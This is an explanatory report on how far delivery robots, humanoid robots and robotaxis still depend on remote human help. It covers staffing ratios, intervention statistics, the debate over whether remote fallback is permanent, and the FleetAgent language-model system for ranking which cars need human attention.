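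The project has taken longer than Woowa first expected. An early Korea Herald report described a 4 km/h test prototype that the company expected to commercialise within two to three years. The robot project began in 2017, but the Gangnam service opened only in 2025. In 2021, Asia Economy's *[Future of Delivery] "Oh?* reported that staff accompanied the robots on the street. The government then decided to stop requiring on-site staff in trials, according to Lee's *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations...Removal of On-site Personnel Accompaniment Requirement*. So Woowa first removed the person beside the robot, and then had each person in the control room oversee more robots.

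### Larger delivery fleets

Other delivery companies are far bigger than Woowa but publish less about remote help. Starship, one of the oldest, has made more than ten million deliveries and runs more than 3,000 robots in eight countries, according to 전. These figures show that pavement robots can work at scale, but not how much of the work people did remotely.

Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 robots in the United States, has reported needing fewer interventions. Rojas writes that its new driving software cut them by a third overall and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. A cut of a third would let each supervisor handle 50% more robots for the same number of interventions, provided they took no longer to resolve. The gain could be smaller in the crowded places. If interventions there fell by a third per kilometre but the robots covered 50% more kilometres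 an hour, each robot would still need help just as often per hour. Deliveries would be faster, but a supervisor couldn't handle any more robots in those areas.

Counts of remote interventions also miss some of the help these robots get. Rojas describes research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck delivery robot. When a passer-by frees a robot before a supervisor responds, the company may record a trip with no intervention. A robot that depends on help from passers-by isn't fully autonomous, and its operator may not know how often they help.

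Coco, based in Los Angeles, launched in 2020 with people remotely driving its delivery robots. This let it run a business before the software was ready, and also produced the examples needed to train that software. In 2025 it set up a research laboratory to use the data from those years of driving to automate the robots. Companies making humanoid robots are now attempting something similar with much harder tasks.

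### Humanoids

A remote person can do three jobs for a humanoid robot. They can complete a chore that the software hasn't learned, rescue the robot after a failure, or demonstrate a movement to record training data for the software. A demonstration is not remote fallback, because the company may want it even when nothing has gone wrong. But one session can do all three. Someone who takes over after a robot drops a plate might finish loading the dishwasher and leave the company with a recording it can train on.

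The Norwegian-American company 1X includes remote human help as part of its product. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a home humanoid that costs $20,000 or $499 a month, with the first American deliveries planned for 2026. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it through the job remotely. 1X promised that employees would take control only with the owner's approval, and that owners could mark parts of the home off limits.

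Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, and a person wearing a virtual reality headset controlled everything it did for her. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, expected it to do most chores by itself when it reached customers, though not always well. He also told Stern that the company needed data from homes to improve the product. That gives 1X a reason to want remote sessions in the early years.

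Guided chores need a lot of labour, since each one occupies a person for as long as it lasts. If 10,000 owners each booked an hour a week, 1X would need 250 people working 40-hour weeks, even with no gaps between bookings. At $30 an hour, each owner's sessions would cost 1X about $130 a month, roughly a quarter of the subscription price. 1X could therefore afford to offer guided chores as a supplement, but not as the usual way of doing housework.

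The share of chores a robot completes alone would be as misleading a measure of autonomy as the share of distance in Seoul. Suppose NEO does nine chores by itself in ten minutes each, and a remote employee takes 40 minutes over a tenth. The robot does 90% of the chores alone, but a person controls it for 31% of its working time. NEO would look much less autonomous by share of working time, which determines how many remote employees 1X needs.

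Figure, a Californian competitor, has used remote control mostly to collect data. It trained the first version of Helix, the software that controls its robots, on only about 500 hours of remotely controlled movements, which is about three months' work for one person on a 40-hour week. In September 2025, Figure announced a project with the property company Brookfield to record people doing everyday tasks in homes, so that its robots could also learn from video of humans.

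Figure also aimed for zero human interventions per shift in one particular job. Its robots spent about 11 months loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. A factory is a good place to attempt this because the robot repeats the same movements in a fixed workspace. For the same reason, success there wouldn't show that the robot could manage without help in an unfamiliar home kitchen.

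Tesla has also moved away from using remote control to collect training data. Its staff used to wear motion-capture suits and virtual reality headsets to generate movements for its humanoid, Optimus, but Business Insider reported in 2025 that the company was switching to camera recordings of people doing tasks. If such recordings work as well as remote demonstrations, humanoid companies could stop using remote operators for training long before they can stop using them to rescue robots.

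The public has sometimes had trouble telling how much Optimus does on its own. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests, and attendees and later press reports established that people were assisting them remotely. In 2024, Musk expected more than 1,000 of the robots to be working at Tesla by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he acknowledged that Tesla's factories weren't yet using them in a material way.

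Shipments are therefore a poor measure of progress with humanoids. A company could deliver thousands of robots and still have people control them remotely for most of their work. A buyer would need to know how many hours of remote control each hour of useful work takes to judge how far 1X, Figure or Tesla has got, with demonstrations counted separately from chores and rescues.

### Is anyone planning for zero?

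The companies' dated targets stop short of removing remote humans entirely. Avride's 2027 date applies to people in its cars, and Pony.ai's target for the end of 2025 was a higher ratio of vehicles to remote staff. Figure's goal of zero interventions per shift was for one factory job. Waymo has given no date for ending its cars' requests for help.

A higher ratio of robots to controllers reduces the number of remote workers only if it rises faster than the fleet grows. At launch, Woowa needed about two controllers on duty for its four robots, and it now needs one for about 20. But Kim told 전 that he expects the business to become profitable at 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide. At 20 robots per controller, that fleet would need 100 to 150 people on duty. Even if interventions fell eightfold again and the ratio rose by the same factor, to 160, the fleet would need 13 to 19 people on duty, many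 more than today.

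## Is remote human fallback temporary or permanent?

Researchers disagree about whether a robot company should ever run without remote staff. Some expect software to eventually stop needing remote help, while others think fleets will always need human oversight. A third group expects remote staff to remain but to manage whole fleets instead of being responsible for individual robots.

### The case that it is temporary

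Most of the argument that remote fallback is temporary comes from companies' letters to Senator Markey, though none of the companies predicted that requests would reach zero. Waymo expects its requests per mile to keep falling. If software learns from each case that people resolve, people will have fewer cases to resolve. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if no specialist answers, so they shouldn't need remote help for safety.

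The argument gets stronger once we count human mistakes. Suppose remote agents are wrong 1% of the time and the car always does what they say. If the car's own best guess would be wrong 10% of the time, asking an agent cuts errors to a tenth. If better software lowers the car's error rate to 0.1%, asking makes errors ten times more common. Software keeps improving, but people looking at camera images probably won't become much more accurate, so at some point asking could make the car less safe.

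Cars request help in situations that are harder than average, which this calculation ignores. If a car requests help only when its own answer has at least a 20% chance of being wrong, an agent with a 1% error rate is useful however rare the requests are. Better software makes these requests rarer without making the agent's answers less valuable.

Supporters of the temporary view can reply that an unsure car has other options, such as slowing down, taking another street or waiting somewhere safe. These usually cause delays but no injuries, and they work well on a quiet road but badly in a blocked junction. Supporters can also cite Waymo's report of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. But Waymo's cars had remote help available throughout, so the record doesn't measure how safe they would have been without it.

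### The case for lasting oversight

Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, predicts that companies won't eliminate the human role this decade, and probably not in the next. He argues that machine learning is vulnerable to rare but dangerous situations. Cars from two robotaxi companies, for example, have driven into freshly poured concrete. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, agrees that the supply of new situations is effectively infinite, but he expects each solved case to prevent future requests.

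Both can be true. Suppose the number of different situations a fleet has met grows with the square root of its total mileage:

new situations per mile ∝ 1 ÷ √(total miles driven)

Suppose the number of new situations a fleet meets per mile is inversely proportional to the square root of its total mileage. If total mileage rises a hundredfold, new situations per mile fall to a tenth. But if the fleet also drives a hundred times as far each year, it meets ten times as many new situations a year. Under this assumption, requests for human help per mile could fall for decades while the fleet meets more new situations each year.

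Officials also need a person they can give instructions to. Tandon and colleagues found that in many of the incidents they collected, first responders had to contact remote staff or switch off the automation themselves. During the San Francisco blackout, Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The company complied, but Lurie wanted a direct line for such events. Software could pass on an order like his, but someone with authority over the fleet has to be responsible for carrying it out.

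Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure that companies have backup capacity for a catastrophic failure. She told Reuters, in a story carried by Insurance Journal, that the whole point of remote operations is to have people there when the system doesn't respond as it should. She and Koopman would both add permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. Companies bear only part of the harm when their cars block a street, which is a good reason not to leave backup capacity entirely to them.

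Cummings also draws on her research with military drone crews. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) summarises her five lessons, on communication delays, confusing controls, workload, training and planning for failures. In one incident she cites, a Waymo operator told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, although it had already turned red.

Even if all this is true, large remote teams may not be a lasting safety layer. A small emergency desk could take the mayor's call and stop the fleet. Metro systems keep controllers permanently but hardly rely on them to prevent collisions. Cummings's premise also implies a gap in her remedy, because extra agents can't help a car that doesn't request help.

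Her best reply is that many current cars stop and wait for people, so staffing still determines how long they block the road. Her fifth lesson also covers more than staffing, since military drones may fly to a safe area or land by themselves when they lose contact. A regulator could require both backup staff and cars that can clear a junction alone.

Such a regulator should be careful about rewarding companies for making fewer requests for remote help. Koopman warns that counting requests harms safety if it pressures a company to reduce them. A company could lower the count overnight by making its cars ask only when they are more doubtful.

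### The case that the job changes form

Pony.ai's remote staff say in KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* that the company's cars used to ask for help with slow vehicles, street-cleaning trucks and cars parked at the roadside. The cars now usually get past these by themselves, and the staff spend more time on unusual cases and passengers. One worker, whom KrASIA calls Yu Fei, spends much of her day reminding riders to fasten seat belts and close doors.

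Yu's work was different during a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025. The cars pulled over by themselves, and for several hours she checked that each had stopped safely and called the passengers still inside. These interviews with employees show one person managing an incident across many cars, but they don't include counts of requests, so we can't tell from them how much of the job has changed.

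The autonomous trucking company Bot Auto already says its remote assistants do none of the driving, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*. They deal with police and first responders, and can take limited actions with the truck during an incident.

Smith gives the best reason to manage the fleet as a whole. Some robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. An agent who handles each car separately may give a car good advice that it can't follow because another car is in the way.

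Suppose 20 cars are stuck in a line and only the front one can move. If an agent knows the order, 20 answers clear the line. If the agent picks cars at random and blocked cars keep asking, it takes 20 attempts on average to find the first car that can move, then 19 to find the next, and so on:

20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 attempts

At 30 seconds each, that takes 105 minutes instead of ten. Smith suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. This is one way that could happen. A map showing which cars block which would reduce the delay much more than extra agents would.

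Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have also called for developers, regulators and local officials to make joint emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and a public that has come to depend on driverless vehicles. A remote assistant handling one request can't decide whether the city needs a street more for ambulances or for an evacuation.

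The main objection is that managing a fleet is harder for people to do well. Feng, a researcher at NC State, warns that remote operators get bored when little happens and may then miss events that need a response, but can be overwhelmed when too much happens. Someone who rarely handles individual cars may lose the skill to judge them, and a wrong order to a fleet can affect thousands of vehicles at once.

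A company can reduce these risks by running regular drills and having a second person approve orders that affect a whole city. Passenger calls might keep staff busy between emergencies, but they will also multiply during an emergency, as they did for Yu. The person who decides where the fleet goes therefore shouldn't also have to calm riders.

This view doesn't imply a small workforce. KrASIA cites Goldman Sachs forecasts that the number of vehicles per remote worker will rise from six to 26 by 2035, while the world's commercial robotaxi fleet grows from about 7,000 in 2025 to six million. If that ratio applied worldwide, the number of remote workers would rise from about 1,200 to 230,000. (The ratio probably counts everyone employed, not just people on duty, since Waymo already has 43 cars per agent on duty.)

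### How FleetAgent ranks cars

Software could help one person look after many more cars by choosing which cars to show that person. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), a paper on sharing a few human supervisors among many learning robots, describes earlier systems that filtered robots' requests for help or weighed the benefits of asking against the drawbacks.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FleetAgent*, go further by assessing cars that have not asked. Their system, from Purdue University and Toyota InfoTech Labs, works in four steps:

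1. Each car sends a short message listing nearby lane lines and crossings, the objects it has detected, where it expects them to move, and the path it plans to take.
2. Software in a data centre picks out the items most relevant to that path.
3. A language model describes the scene, explains what the car is doing and judges whether the plan is sound.
4. The model scores the urgency of human help from 0 to 10. A safe and efficient plan gets 0, a safe but inefficient one gets 5, and an immediate danger gets 10.

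An operator could then start with the highest score and read the description before looking at the scene. The message is about 40 kilobytes, 1/625 the size of the raw camera images, so a company could send one from every car. This could help with the condition that remote staff can do least about, which is that the robot must ask for help.

To test the scores, Peng and colleagues took recordings of human driving and replaced some of the drivers' paths with unsuitable ones, such as speeding up where the driver had kept a steady speed. Google's Gemini model drafted the correct descriptions and scores, and people checked them. FleetAgent's score counted as a failure if it was below the correct score or more than two points above it.

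FleetAgent failed on 12.12% of the 1,982 test samples. The language model it is built on failed on 15.14% when given the same information as text. FleetAgent had an advantage because it was trained on this task, while the other model had only seen examples in its instructions.

The failure rate is also less impressive than it looks, because only 289 of the samples used altered paths. If the correct score were 0 for every human path and higher for every altered path, a program that always answered 0 would fail on just 14.6% of samples. FleetAgent's 240 or so failures could include many of the dangerous plans or very few. Some may also be trivial, such as a 9 that should have been a 10. An operator would need separate counts of missed urgent cases and false alarms.

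FleetAgent took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond. A car at 30 mph travels about 59 metres in that time, so the system could flag a car heading into a long roadworks zone but not one about to hit a child. Peng and colleagues tested it only on recorded data, without human operators. They plan to study whether it improves operators' decisions.

### Does the checking software fail independently?

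FleetAgent receives the car's own list of nearby objects. If the car has missed a road worker, the worker won't be on the list, and FleetAgent may rate a path through them as safe. The tests altered the planned paths, not the lists of objects, so they don't show what happens when the car misses something.

Suppose a fleet makes 100 dangerous mistakes without asking for help. In 60 of them the car misreads the scene, and in the other 40 it reads the scene correctly but plans badly. A checker that catches 80% of the bad plans and none of the misreadings will stop 32 mistakes and leave 68, which is a reduction of about 1.5 times. If the safety case were based on the checker catching 80% of all mistakes, it would overstate the reduction as fivefold.

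Sending camera images would make the checker more independent but would add delay. In laboratory tests on a public 5G network, Peng and colleagues measured delays of 800 to 1,000 milliseconds for full images and 80 to 200 milliseconds for the short messages. A company could send the short messages routinely and add images near schools, roadworks and emergency scenes. Even then, a dirty lens would affect both the checker and the car.

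### What remains human if software chooses or answers?

Software that filters requests for help is most useful when staff can't review them all. Suppose cars send 1,000 requests in an hour, ten of them dangerous, and staff have time for only 100. If they pick at random, they see one dangerous request on average. If the software puts nine of the ten in its top 100, they see nine. But if staff have time for all 1,000 and the software still shows them only 100, they needlessly miss one dangerous request. The software should therefore rank the requests and discard some only when there are more than staff can review.

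A filter's description of the scene can also make people more willing to agree with the filter, as explanations did in the student experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues. Koopman imagines an agent under time pressure who is unsure whether a shape is a pedestrian, reads a language model's message not to worry, and presses "proceed". Showing the video before the description could reduce this risk.

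Koopman also expects cost pressure to lead companies to have chatbots answer the requests instead of people. This is reasonable in some ways, because software in a data centre can use more computing power than a car carries, doesn't get tired, and could answer a thousand cars at once in a blackout if the network still worked. But its mistakes would be more correlated than people's. If 500 cars ask human agents about the same unfamiliar sign and each agent has a 2% chance of misreading it, about ten cars get a wrong answer, whereas a single model that misreads the sign could give all 500 the wrong answer.

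When software answers a vehicle's request, the fallback is no longer human, even if the answer comes through the same control room. The safety case should include the software as part of the driving system, and the software should be tested accordingly. People would still decide which questions the software may answer, check samples of its work, talk to officials and passengers, and stop the fleet. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* lists six roles for people: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. Software that answers requests mostly replaces the decision-maker and leaves much of the responder's work to people.

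Replacing the remote human with a program also shouldn't change who is responsible. Koopman would hold the manufacturer accountable when its car accepts bad advice, and that rule works equally well for advice from a person or a program.

### What would favour each view?

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary aid | Harm doesn't rise when cars get no answers, even in a mass emergency | Cars without answers crash more or block ambulances |
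| Lasting oversight | People keep correcting dangerous decisions as the software matures | Corrections become so rare that human errors cause more harm than they prevent |
| Changed form | Closing areas or stopping a service prevents more harm than answering single cars | Most of the benefit still comes from single answers |

A company could test the first view by withholding remote help for a random half of requests. The test could begin in simulation, then move to a closed course, and then to public roads with safety drivers on board. It should exclude cases where withholding help would be wrong, such as when a car is blocking an ambulance. Reviewers who didn't know which cars had received help would compare the outcomes.

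Counting only crashes would take too long. Suppose one request in 100,000 leads to a crash when help is available, and withholding help doubles that rate. The company would need about 2.3 million requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each of Waymo's recent California stops with remote help counted as one request, collecting enough would take about seven years. Measuring near misses, hard braking and minutes of blocked traffic would give an answer sooner, but the company would have to show that these measures predict injuries.

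The test would also have to include a surge, when hundreds of cars lose help at the same time. Koopman suggests that Waymo hold mock disaster drills at its testing facilities and invite city officials. In some drills, the company could switch off remote answers but keep the people who can close streets or stop the fleet. In others, it could keep remote answers but remove those people. Comparing the results would show which kind of help prevents more harm.
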